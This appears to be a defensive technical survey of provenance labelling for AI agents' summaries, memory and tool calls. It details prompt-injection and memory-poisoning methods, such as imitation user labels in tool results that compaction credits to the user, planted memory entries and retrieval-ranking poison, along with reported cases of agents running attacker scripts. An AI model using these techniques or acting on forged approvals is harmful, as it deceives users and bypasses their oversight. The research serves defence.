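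OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, and again does not name the model. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version has a section on using context, including earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that automatically pays invoices checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

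Separating what was said from what was inferred is a good start for labelling, although "inferred" could cover a conclusion from the user's words, a paraphrase of a web page or a recalled fact. But the Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use don't yet fully follow it. Ranking instructions also determines which ones a model should follow, while an integrity label shows whether a value can be trusted. The remembered address is a value and conflicts with nothing the user said, so a model could rank every instruction correctly and still upload the file to a scammer.

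### When a summary replaces the conversation

An agent that works for long enough fills its context. Coding agents handle this by compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation, the program discards the original, and the agent continues from the summary. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested whether nine coding agents keep track of who wrote what during compaction.

Five of the agents flatten the conversation into a single string before summarising it, with a plain-text label in front of each message to show its role. They don't escape (alter) text in files and web pages that looks like one of these labels, so a web page can contain text that looks exactly like a message from the user. The other four agents give the summarising model a list of messages with the role in a separate field, which text in a web page can't change.

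Dabirsiaghi planted the same forged user approval for a specific command in a tool result for every agent. He then ran each agent's real summarisation prompt and message format five times with each of three models. A judge model decided whether each summary recorded the approval as coming from the user.

| Agent | How it passes on the conversation | Summaries that credited the approval to the user |
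|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Flattened text | 15 of 15 for each agent |
| OpenHands | Flattened text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Flattened text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Separate role field | 0 of 15 for each agent |

Without the forgery, no summary from any agent recorded such an approval. In a separate test on pi, adding the imitation label raised the forged text's success rate from 6% to 87%. Summaries from Codex and Continue often kept the command but attributed it to a document, which does little harm because the source is still recorded.

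A warning in the prompt helped only somewhat. Gemini CLI instructs the summarising model to ignore any instructions in the history. Dabirsiaghi tested that prompt with and without the warning on flattened text, which Gemini CLI itself doesn't use. The warning reduced the attack's success rate from 53% to 46% with Anthropic's model, from 83% to 62% with OpenAI's and from 86% to 60% with Zhipu's. The attack can work even if the summarising model doesn't obey the forged text, because the model's job is to record what looks like the user's wishes.

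Over five rounds of compaction, pi's summaries kept attributing the forgery to the user, at the same 67% rate in every round. By the second round, the tool result that could have exposed the forgery was gone.

### Whether the agent acts on the summary

A false line in a summary doesn't always lead to an action. Dabirsiaghi gave pi's summaries to a simple test agent that could run commands in a sandbox. The agent ran the attacker's command in 5 of 5 runs after a conversation of about 26,000 tokens, and in 2 of 5 after one of about 263,000. A genuine approval from the user produced the same counts at both lengths, so the agent was more cautious after the long conversation but equally cautious about forged and genuine approvals.

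Dabirsiaghi also tested the complete pi program with a scripted user. The agent inspected the attacker's script and at first refused to run it. After compaction, it ran the script in three of the six sessions with the forged line. In six matching sessions without that line, it refused after compaction in five, and in the sixth it ran the script before any compaction. The test had few sessions and used one model, and the script was harmless. In other live tests, a script that would have stolen passwords never ran, even when the summary listed it as approved. pi has no permission prompts, whereas Codex blocks network access by default, which would have stopped this command.

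The agent's own earlier reasoning gave some protection when it survived compaction. In another experiment, where the conversation included a thorough inspection that ended in a refusal, the agent executed the command in only 1 of 40 runs with forged text. Some of these forgeries imitated the assistant and claimed that it had already verified the script. The summarising model sometimes caught this by comparing the claim with the tool results. It cannot check a user's approval this way, nor a remembered address, which no tool result in the conversation confirms or contradicts.

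### Repairing the summary

Dabirsiaghi proposes four changes, in order of how much work they take:

1. Escape the role labels in tool results before flattening the conversation.
2. Compare every claim that the summary credits to the user with the user's real messages, which the program still holds, and mark unsupported claims as unattributed.
3. Store a source with each item in the summary, and keep it through later summaries.
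4. Give the summary a role of its own instead of the user's, or at least mark clearly where it begins and ends.

Escaping is a small change that should reduce the attack's success rate to roughly that of text without a label. Comparing claims is harder because summaries paraphrase. A check for exact matches demoted 72% to 100% of legitimate content. A better version tests whether a claim is closer to untrusted text than to anything the user wrote. It caught 77% of the forged approvals and demoted 2% of legitimate claims. Dabirsiaghi wrote all the test attacks before the check existed, and he expects that an attacker could get past it by imitating the user's wording.

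These repairs deal with text forged to look like the user's, but a recalled address can cause trouble without any forgery. A summary might record that the user wants the March file sent to Ostrey at a certain address, when the user supplied only the name and the model supplied the address. Escaping doesn't help here, and the comparison would probably pass the line too, because most of it matches the user's request and the address appears in no untrusted text. Storing a source with each item would help, provided that "model weights" is a possible source and the address has a separate entry from the name.

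The summarising model can also add a value recalled from its weights that no message contained. A summary's label should therefore be the join of the weights' label and the labels of everything the summary covers. Summarising an untrusted conversation then can't make it trusted. To keep the agent useful, the program can store the user's messages word for word outside the summary, each with its own label, and let the monitor take addresses from those messages.

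### Detecting changes to stored turns

Someone with access to the stored conversation can change it directly, without waiting for a summary. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites a study of 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins sent the conversation history without protecting it against changes, and a forged history made prompt injection three to eight times as successful.

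Giovanny and colleagues tested a simple protection. After each turn, the program computes a digest of the stored history Hₜ, like the digest a developer computes for a weights file:

dₜ = hash(Hₜ)

Before the next turn, it computes the digest of whatever history H′ it is about to send:

if hash(H′) ≠ dₜ, discard H′ and restore the last clean copy

The check caught 126 of 126 altered histories with each of two models and raised no alarms in 600 unaltered sessions. The choice of model couldn't have affected these results, because the check reads only the stored text. It caught none of 20 attacks in which the attacker also replaced the saved digest, so the program must keep digests out of reach of anyone who can edit the history. It also caught none of 20 attacks that put the false claim in the current message, because those attacks didn't alter any stored text.

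The typical turn took 11.6% longer with one model and 13.8% longer with another, above the researchers' target of 5%. Hashing takes microseconds, so much of the difference may come from variation in the hosted models' response times.

Giovanny and colleagues state the limit of the method as a lemma, "Integrity is not truth". A matching digest shows that the history is the one the program stored, but the program can store a false statement correctly. If the model recalls a scammer's address in its reply, the program hashes that reply and then protects the wrong address from change. Compaction has the same limit, because the program replaces the history with the summary and the new digest would protect a forged approval in it just as it would a real one.

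### How often agents repeat a planted claim

The two available studies disagree about how much harm a false claim in the history does. In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims into conversations in 12 operational subject areas, presenting them, for example, as a recap of earlier work or a handover note. They ran the conversations through four frameworks for building agents, all with the small model GPT-4o mini, and counted an attack as successful if the answer closely matched the false claim in meaning.

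| Framework | Answers that repeated the false claim | Correct answers in clean sessions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 66.9% | 61.3% |
| LangChain | 78.0% | 87.5% |
| LangGraph | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| AutoGen | 92.8% | 90.3% |

No framework produced the false claims when the researchers left them out of the history. When included, the claims persisted across three consecutive questions, at rates of 60.4% to 64.6% with OpenClaw and above 91% with LangGraph and AutoGen. Those two frameworks have the model review its draft answer, yet they did worse than LangChain, which answers directly. The review step uses the same poisoned history, so it has little basis for rejecting the claims. OpenClaw's lower rate may not reflect better security, because it also gave the fewest correct answers in clean sessions.

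Giovanny and colleagues found far lower rates when they altered what a model had supposedly said earlier. Without any protection, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the false claim in 0.1% or 3.6% of turns, depending on the kind of alteration, and GLM-4.5-Air did so in 2.5% or 5.6%. Because these rates were already so low, the digest check made little measurable difference to the answers. An explicit instruction to accept the claim succeeded much more often, at 94.0% and 84.2%.

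The studies used different models, claim wording and scoring. The subject of the claims probably matters too. Giovanny and colleagues used general knowledge, such as mathematics, where a model can often reject a false claim using what it learned in training. It can't do this for a claim about one company's operations. Ostrey's address is closer to the second case, so a designer should expect the model to accept whatever address the history contains. Neither study measured how often an agent then used the claim in a tool call.

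### Carrying the labels along

An agent needs a digest to check that a stored turn is unaltered and a label to tell what influenced it. The table illustrates this with a wrong address in the history.

| How the wrong address got there | Digest of the stored history | Labels carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited a stored reply | Catches the change | Miss it, because the new text keeps the old label |
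| The reply took it from an untrusted page | Misses it | Mark it U |
| A summary credited the page's address to the user | Misses it, because the program saved the summary | Mark it U, if the page's label survives compaction |
| The model recalled it | Misses it | Give it the label of the weights |

The labels need protection too, since an attacker who can edit a reply can also change its label from U to T. The program can prevent this by including each message's role, sources and label in the text it hashes.

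In the last row, the outcome depends on the label the designer gave the weights, even if the record of how the address entered the conversation is complete and unaltered.

Repetition shouldn't change that outcome. By the time of the upload, the address may appear in three replies and a summary, but all four are copies of one statement from the weights. The monitor should count them as one source, not as several sources that agree. The address should keep its first label until the user confirms it or the program finds it in a record that somebody has checked.

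## Labelling memory kept across sessions

When an agent loads a note from an earlier session, its source email or web page is usually unavailable, so a monitor has to rely on the label that the program stored with the note.

Attackers can exploit this delay. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated SpAIware, an attack in which a hostile web page made ChatGPT save instructions to its memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) cites two earlier research attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA. AgentPoison plants entries that the agent retrieves in response to a trigger, and MINJA inserts malicious records into memory using only ordinary queries.

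An entry needs a label at every step of its life.

| Step | Label the entry needs |
|---|---|
| Write | The join of the labels of everything that influenced it, plus a list of those sources, including the model's weights |
| Merge | The same label as before, because the program merges only entries with equal labels |
| Retrieve | Its stored label, which joins the label of the context |
| Act | Its stored label, checked for each value that directs the action |
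| Expire | An expiry date if it is untrusted, and a new trusted entry if the user confirms the value |
| Delete | Its list of sources, so that the program can find everything derived from a bad one |

### Writing an entry without raising its authority

In many memory systems, a model rewrites what the agent has read into short notes. Like conversation summaries, these notes can hide the source of the information. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that tells the agent to resume a workflow called PM-A011 for future monitor setups. The stored note presents this as the user's own workflow and contains no suspicious wording for a filter to catch. In a later session, the agent follows the note.

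Memory software can launder a claim, turning a casual remark into a flat statement, even without an attacker. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on a casual remark that a user called Alice had become an administrator. Both products rewrote it as a flat statement every time, while a store that kept the original words never did. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session the agent never saw. The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

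Notes can also widen a permission. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's "go ahead, no need to check with me" becomes a standing rule not to ask before taking actions. That note derives entirely from the user, so a source label alone would mark it trusted. The program also has to store which task the permission was for.

The rule that Xu and colleagues propose against laundering is called non-amplification. For each claim q in a note,

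authority(q) ≤ min authority(oᵢ)

where the minimum covers every observation oᵢ that supports the claim. Rewriting can preserve information but can't raise its authority. The only exception is a confirmation that the program itself recorded, for the same user, target, type of risk and scope.

The system has six levels of authority, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The program assigns the level based on the channel the text came through, and the model that writes the note can't change it. Before an action, a gate finds the memories that the action's arguments came from and takes the lowest level among them. Reading needs at least "external", opening a saved workflow needs "user history", and anything that sends, buys, deletes or changes a password needs "user-confirmed".

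When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the notes, only 8.3% of attacks based on the AgentDojo benchmark led to the harmful action, but 99.0% of the stored notes made their source look more trustworthy than it was. A low attack success rate can therefore occur even when nearly all the notes are mislabelled. Writing the source into the text of the note did not help. In a set of invented cases, 96.7% of attacks succeeded when the text included the source, compared with 86.7% when it did not.

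With the gate in place, no attack succeeded in any of the main tests, and every legitimate action that a user had confirmed went ahead. The design nearly guarantees that no attack would succeed in these tests, because none of the malicious cases had a genuine confirmation. The tests with damaged labels are more informative. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they removed the source from 20% of entries, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went ahead.

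None of the six levels describes the model's weights. If a value in a proposed action matches no memory, the gate uses the lowest level among the retrieved entries. Taken literally, this would allow an upload to an address the model recalled from its weights whenever every retrieved entry is user-confirmed. The paper also states that ambiguous cases should fail closed, and a designer who copies the gate should apply that rule to values that match no memory.

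### Showing labels to the model or enforcing them

A model might respect a label it can read, which would make a separate gate unnecessary. Motwani (2026) tested this in *Ask, Forget, Repair* with six current models, each acting as a back-office assistant. Each run simulated 60 sessions in which the agent learned payment accounts and contacts for 20 invented companies. The user stated 20 details, genuine outside documents supplied 15, and other documents contained 30 malicious items. Each model completed five runs and so faced 150 malicious items.

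Motwani compared an unlabelled memory store with two versions that labelled every entry. In one, the model could read the labels but nothing enforced them. In the other, the surrounding program also blocked untrusted entries from starting an action, asked the user before using an untrusted value in an action, and never merged trusted entries with untrusted ones. A simulated user answered these requests and approved one in ten of the bad ones.

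| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks, labels shown | Attacks, labels enforced | Requests completed unaided, no defence | Requests completed unaided, labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% |
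| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% |

The last two columns come from runs without an attacker, and "unaided" means that the agent got the request right without involving the user.

Showing the labels nearly stopped the attacks on four models but not on Llama or GPT-6.1 Terra. When a trusted and an untrusted entry were both available and a model used one, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. The failures came when only untrusted entries were available. Llama then acted on them in 347 of 349 cases, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never did. The next version of a model may not behave like the current one, which is a good reason to enforce the labels.

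Older models did worse in Kwon's earlier tests. They granted access because of a confident sentence in memory, whether it had no source, came "from a user" or falsely cited a system of record. An "unverified" tag helped only some models. Telling the agents to distrust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but they then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was right.

With labels enforced and no attack under way, every model in Motwani's test completed 86% of requests without the user's help. The other 14% each needed an exchange with the user. The test's design fixed this share, because 15 legitimate facts came from outside and each needed one exchange the first time an action depended on it, which affected 15 of the 105 requests. Formal confirmation prompts were rarer, at 9.9 per 100 requests for Llama, 6.5 for Terra, 1.1 for Luna and none for the rest. The careful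 models asked the user an ordinary question instead.

The burden thus grows with the number of outside facts an agent relies on rather than the number of requests, which is encouraging for an agent that pays the same suppliers every month. But the simulated user always knew the right answer, whereas a real user might copy a wrong one from the same malicious email. Approval also remains a weak point. When the simulated user accepted half of the bad requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 15.3% of the time.

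### What merging costs

The careful models completed fewer requests when the program only showed the labels than when it enforced them, because of how it merged entries. Every five sessions, it combined entries on the same topic. When it only showed the labels, it gave each combined entry the lowest trust and earliest expiry of its parts. This is the ordinary join rule, and it is safe, but it also turned the user's own statements into untrusted entries.

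Suppose the user gives the agent Ostrey's address, and the agent later reads a different one in an email. Merging the two leaves one entry, labelled untrusted. A careful model asks the user for the address, stores the answer, and loses it again at the next merge. For Gemini, 80 of the 155 exchanges with the user were about a detail the user had already supplied. With attacks present, the detail Sonnet needed was missing in 12% of requests when labels were only shown, and in 2% when the program enforced them and kept trusted entries separate.

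Motwani also cites *When Memory Becomes Authority*, in which task success fell to about 5% when a combined memory took the most restrictive label of any of its sources. Storing information with different trust levels in separate entries avoids this without weakening the join rule.

### Why a lower rank is a poor defence

A store may hold thousands of entries, and the program has to choose a few to load, so it could rank untrusted ones lower. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this in Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops.

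The attack added 360 plain false statements, such as a wrong number of Spotify playlists, to the conversation histories used to answer 120 questions. These statements contained wording from the questions and made up about 1.2% of the stored entries. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A content filter that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test rejected none of the false statements, because they looked like true ones.

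Leaving out some smaller terms, Aegis ranks each entry by

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

where similarity measures how closely the entry matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the agent's own conversations and 0 for untrusted text. With the default weights, wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15, a trusted entry stays ahead only if the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than

0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175

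By copying the wording of the question, the poison gained 0.32. The default setting therefore did almost nothing, and accuracy was 31.7%.

Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, but the new setting excluded nearly all untrusted text, true or false. Karunanidhi then labelled the genuine answers untrusted and removed the poison. In this test, accuracy fell from 85.8% without the trust term to 4.2% with it, as the system retrieved no entry containing an answer for any question.

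Karunanidhi tested only two settings of the weight, but trying more is unlikely to solve the problem. If a true entry and a false one have the same similarity and the same label, they get the same score at every setting. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can be untrusted, which would reserve some room for both trusted and untrusted text, but has not built this.

Ranking matters most when the agent just answers a question, because no action follows for the monitor to block.

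### Capping how far a source can change a belief

Instead of ranking separate notes, a program can store how likely each possible value is and update this with every new claim. Singh built such a memory and limited the reliability of each claim to

r = min(provenance, content)

The provenance score is fixed for each channel, and the content score measures how confident the wording sounds. Confident wording can't raise a claim above its channel's limit. The limit matters because the scorer gave confidently worded poison 0.96 and hedged poison 0.25.

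In a simulation, an attacker submitted up to 50 false claims against four true ones from a trusted source. The attack never succeeded on a channel with a score of 0.2. Taking the majority value failed completely at 10 false claims, and keeping the newest value failed at one.

This result follows from the update rule. With two possible values, each claim multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r). At r = 0.2, that is 0.25, so every repetition makes the value less likely. A true correction from the same channel therefore lowers the odds of the correct value. When Singh sent genuine corrections through a channel with a score of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. An attacker could also make a true address seem less likely by repeating it on an untrusted channel, though Singh did not test this. A claim that can't be trusted should probably leave the odds unchanged.

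The cap also depends on knowing which channel the text originally came from. When poisoned text passed through a trusted tool and took on that tool's score, the attack succeeded every time. It failed again when the simulation gave the text its original low score, but Singh has not built the tracking a real system would need to do this.

### A guess that comes back as a fact

An address the model recalled from its weights can be mistaken for one from a source, whether it appears in a stored note or an earlier reply. Suppose the user asks the agent to save instructions for sending the monthly expenses to Ostrey, and the model fills in the upload address from its weights. When the monitor finds the note a month later, the address may look like one the user supplied, especially if the user was the only other participant in that session.

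The published rules handle this case unevenly. Motwani's system treats anything the model writes after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted, but this rule doesn't cover a guess from a session without outside documents. Under Xu and colleagues' scheme, the guess should be labelled "unknown" because it didn't come through any channel, but a program that labels notes by session could file it under "user history". With that label, the gate would still block an upload, because uploads need a confirmation, but it would let the agent open the address as a saved workflow.

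Rewriting may add false certainty. If the model wrote that the address was "probably" right, a product like those Kwon tested might drop "probably". A mistaken lesson can also gain false certainty. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with travel certificates, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent attributes the failure to the order of its steps and saves advice to reorder them and try again. The paper calls this a self-confirmation trap because the note preserves the error as guidance.

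Repeated use can then multiply the error. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer from a few stored records and save each answer as a new record, without ever deleting any. The researchers put false records in the store at the start. In most runs, these either came to dominate the store or shrank to a small share of it. When every retrieved record contained the same false claim, the models copied it 71.1% of the time for the facts they knew least about, which probably include details like a small firm's address, and 41.1% of the time for those they knew best.

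A filter that admitted only consistent records made matters worse because it favoured the majority claim. Labelling each record's source changed the outcome only when the labels distinguished true records from false ones. A "from the weights" label may therefore do little if the model can ignore it, so the monitor has to act on the label itself.

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give the weights a label of their own. Each record has a role, and material from the model's training has the role ModelPrior. Their rule for this role is:

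ModelPrior → Hypothesis

The model can turn what it recalls into a hypothesis, but no record based on that recall can become an observed event or an attributed report. An observed event needs a verified recording of what happened, and an attributed report needs an authenticated message from a person. A single unverified source rules out both, so a record that combines a guess with the user's words can't be an attributed report.

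If the user later confirms the address, the program can store the confirmation as a new report with its own source, while the guess remains a hypothesis. Copies of the guess add no support, because He and Yu treat two records as independent only if their original sources don't overlap.

He and Yu tested their rules on 24 hand-written cases. The system released all five supported claims, and it released none of the 19 unsafe ones without a qualification. A simpler rule based on source tags released 18 of the unsafe claims. These tests show that the program follows its rules, but they involved no language model. A real system would first have to recognise which parts of a note came from the model's weights.

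The rules also need extending to protect the upload. They cover statements about the agent, the user and their relationships, but exclude general knowledge, so they cover "The user gave this as Ostrey's address" but may not cover "this is Ostrey's address". They also govern what the agent tells people, not which tools it calls. A designer can reuse the ModelPrior role for every stored value and have the monitor refuse any value with that role as an upload destination.

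### Expiry, deletion and recovery

An expiry date limits how long a planted entry can stay in memory before it takes effect, but it also removes useful facts. Motwani set untrusted entries to expire after 20 sessions. With labels enforced and no attacker, the agents found that the right detail was missing in 1% to 7% of requests, depending on the model, although some of those details had never been saved. Values the user confirmed became user statements and did not expire.

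If each note in memory lists its sources, the program can remove a malicious document and everything derived from it after an attack. At the end of each run, Motwani retracted the documents that had carried the planted items. This removed all the planted items that the models had saved when the notes were labelled, but 67% to 93% of them stayed in memory without labels, because the notes didn't record where they came from.

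In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) compared seven ways to clean a store containing 30 poisoned entries. The score combined the share of poison removed, the share of useful memory kept and resistance to the poison coming back. Doing nothing and deleting everything both scored zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while a set of content detectors scored 0.036. Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the software that did well on it, but the weak result for content detectors is consistent with Karunanidhi's result.

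Deleting memories by source failed when an entry mixed a malicious instruction with a true fact from a trusted source. No automatic method removed the instruction without destroying the fact, so memorywire sets such entries aside for a person to review. Even ordinary repairs often remove too much. In *MemSecBench* (2026), 86.3% of the successfully poisoned cases passed a check that the poison was gone, but only 62.5% passed a check that harmless memories had survived. Labelling each claim rather than each session should reduce this damage.

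The program also has to account for records derived from the original entry. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that summaries, search indexes and copies can bring deleted content back. He and Yu handle derived records by checking what support remains after a source is retracted. A claim keeps its support only if another complete set of valid sources remains.

When an agent stores a model's guess, the entry should list the exact version of the weights as its source, for example by their digest. If Ostrey's address came from a poisoned model, installing a clean model does not change the stored note, and the new model may treat the old address as established fact. If someone later finds that the listed version was poisoned, the program can retract every value that depended on it, except those the user has since confirmed.

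## One task under each labelling, and how to test the design

Suppose the user asks the agent to send the March expense file to Ostrey. The agent proposes three calls, which would save a covering note, upload the file to an address the agent remembers, and store that address in memory for next month. The address isn't in the context, and the agent has read no outside data.

### The upload under the three choices

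| Call | Model trusted | Model untrusted | Trust set value by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a covering note written from memory | Runs | Waits for the user | Runs, because the text is only content |
| Upload the file to the remembered address | Runs | Waits for the user | Waits until someone vouches for the address |
| Store the address in memory | Runs, and the entry counts as trusted | Waits for the user | Runs, and the entry keeps the label of the weights |
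| Questions for the user | 0 | 3 | 1 |

If the designer trusts the model, the user never learns that the address was a guess, and next month the agent reads it back as a trusted entry. Some current software works this way. Microsoft describes an experimental feature of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, that updates the label of the context each time a tool result arrives. If the model recalls a value before a tool result arrives, the label does not change. One of Microsoft's sample policies allows the agent to post a message whenever the context is trusted.

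If the designer labels everything the model writes untrusted, the user must answer three questions, and only the one about the address matters. The user has fewer questions to answer with Kairos because it releases values that match a trusted source, so for uploads it behaves more like the last column.

Setting trust separately for each value leaves only one question for the user, about the address. If the user confirms it, the program can store it and won't need to ask again for next month's upload.

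### A thousand calls with invented numbers

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 consequential calls. In 200 of them, an authority-bearing value appears nowhere in the context, and 2 of those 200 values are hostile. The user typed the values in the other 800 calls. These counts are invented.

Let e be the share of values whose origin the monitor gets wrong, and a the share of hostile values that the user approves when asked. Setting trust value by value then gives

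questions = 200(1 − e) + 800e  
hostile calls run = 2[e + (1 − e)a]

A monitor that distrusts everything the model writes asks about all 1,000 calls, so 2a hostile calls run regardless of e. A monitor that trusts the model asks about none, so both hostile calls run in every case. The table compares the other two choices. The fractions are averages over many batches of 1,000 calls.

| Origins wrong (e) | Hostile values the user approves (a) | Model untrusted: questions | Model untrusted: hostile calls run | Value by value: questions | Value by value: hostile calls run |
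|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 22.6% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 336 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 40.3% | 1,000 | 0.8 | 200 | 0.8 |
| 22.6% | 40.3% | 1,000 | 0.8 | 336 | 1.1 |
| 22.6% | 86.4% | 1,000 | 1.7 | 336 | 1.8 |

The error rates come from real tests, none of which involved recalled addresses. PACT got 22.6% of origins wrong on real tools. The table counts every such error as mistaking a recalled value for a typed one or the reverse, which is harsher than PACT's actual mix of errors. The two approval rates come from studies of people supervising agents.

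With perfect labels and a careful user, setting trust value by value works best because it stops both hostile calls with a fifth of the questions. Wrong labels add 181 needless questions about typed values and let about one hostile call in four run without a question. A careless user does more damage than wrong labels. In the last row, the monitor that asks 1,000 questions stops only 0.3 hostile calls on average, and the one that asks 336 stops 0.2. Reducing that damage requires better ways to vouch for a value.

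### Lists, registries and reputation services

A check can endorse a remembered address only if the check doesn't draw on the source that may have poisoned the address.

| What vouches for the address | Independent of the poisoned source? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Yes, if a person filled it from contracts or invoices | Entries go out of date or become too broad |
| Official registry | Yes, but an attacker may be able to register there | Shows that a name exists, not that it belongs to Ostrey |
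| Reputation service | Mostly, since it doesn't use the model's weights | Has no record of new or small sites |
| User | Yes, if the user checks somewhere else | Approves without checking |
| Second model | Often not, if it learned from the same web pages | Accepts the same false address |

If the monitor requires every upload address to be on an **allowlist**, errors about where an address came from no longer matter. The formulas don't show this advantage. The list also reduces the number of questions the user gets. If it covers 150 of the 198 harmless recalled values, the user gets 50 questions instead of 200, and 1 in 25 concerns a hostile value instead of 1 in 100.

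Lists tend to loosen over time, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of those rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. The equivalent mistake for Ostrey would be to allow every address at a large file-hosting company because Ostrey's upload page is there.

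A **registry** helps if it establishes who owns a name. In Churilov's test, four of the 104 package names that all five models invented were in a section of the JavaScript registry that belongs to one organisation, so no outsider could register them. Most names have no such protection. Of the 104 names, 54 were one character away from a real package. *Names Can Hurt* lists registered names such as "skimage" that a model might easily suggest instead of the real package, "scikit-image".

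A **reputation service** can identify an address as malicious but can't confirm that one is safe, because a malicious address may not be listed yet. Chen and colleagues found 1,853 malicious domains that models wrote in response to requests naming no scam site, and 1,105 of them were missing from both of the study's starting blocklists. The monitor should therefore treat an address with no record as unknown, not safe.

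### What people notice when an agent asks

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer, a second model that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making that reviewer the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

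The fall during a session matters for the choice of label. If the designer distrusts everything the model writes, the user reaches the fiftieth question sooner and is likely to be less careful when the hostile address appears. The table assumes the same approval rate for both designs, so it makes the one with more questions look slightly better than it is.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. When participants had to decide on every action, they approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. They approved calling the airport to confirm a flight 88.2% of the time, but posting publicly about the trip only 20.6%.

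Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. So users who write their own policy may still have to judge a remembered address later. None of these actions came from an attacker, but the pattern is discouraging because people most readily approved actions that seemed to fit the task. The upload to Ostrey fits the task because the user asked for it.

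*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, suggests the same problem. In the survey, 63.6% of respondents said they look harder at unexpected requests, but the upload is expected. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may underreport this.

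Even an attentive user may lack the information to judge the address. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. The text "Upload to ostrey.example?" doesn't show that the model guessed the address. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports it examined. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request told the user too little.

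It helps to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. A sandbox can't resolve the question about Ostrey, because the upload has to leave the sandbox, but it can remove many of the routine questions that come before that one.

The approval question can also be improved. Microsoft suggests that a request for approval should highlight where untrusted data came from. For a recalled address, the program could state that the model supplied it from memory and that it appears in no source in the conversation. It could then ask the user to paste the address from an invoice instead of clicking "yes". Nobody has tested this for recalled addresses, but it would at least make the user look somewhere other than the agent's output. Anthropic's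 data are somewhat encouraging, because users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests.

### When the second opinion comes from another model

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

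p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Dividing by p₁ gives the chance that the second model accepts a false claim the first has already accepted. If both models accept the same share p, this simplifies to

p + ρ(1 − p)

Suppose that p is 10%, an invented figure. If the errors were independent, the second model would accept 10% of the first model's false claims. Using small classifiers that read the models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With those values, the second model would accept 42% of the false claims if it came from the same family and 33% if it came from a different one. Choosing a model from another company helps, but the second model would still accept far more false claims than it would if the errors were independent.

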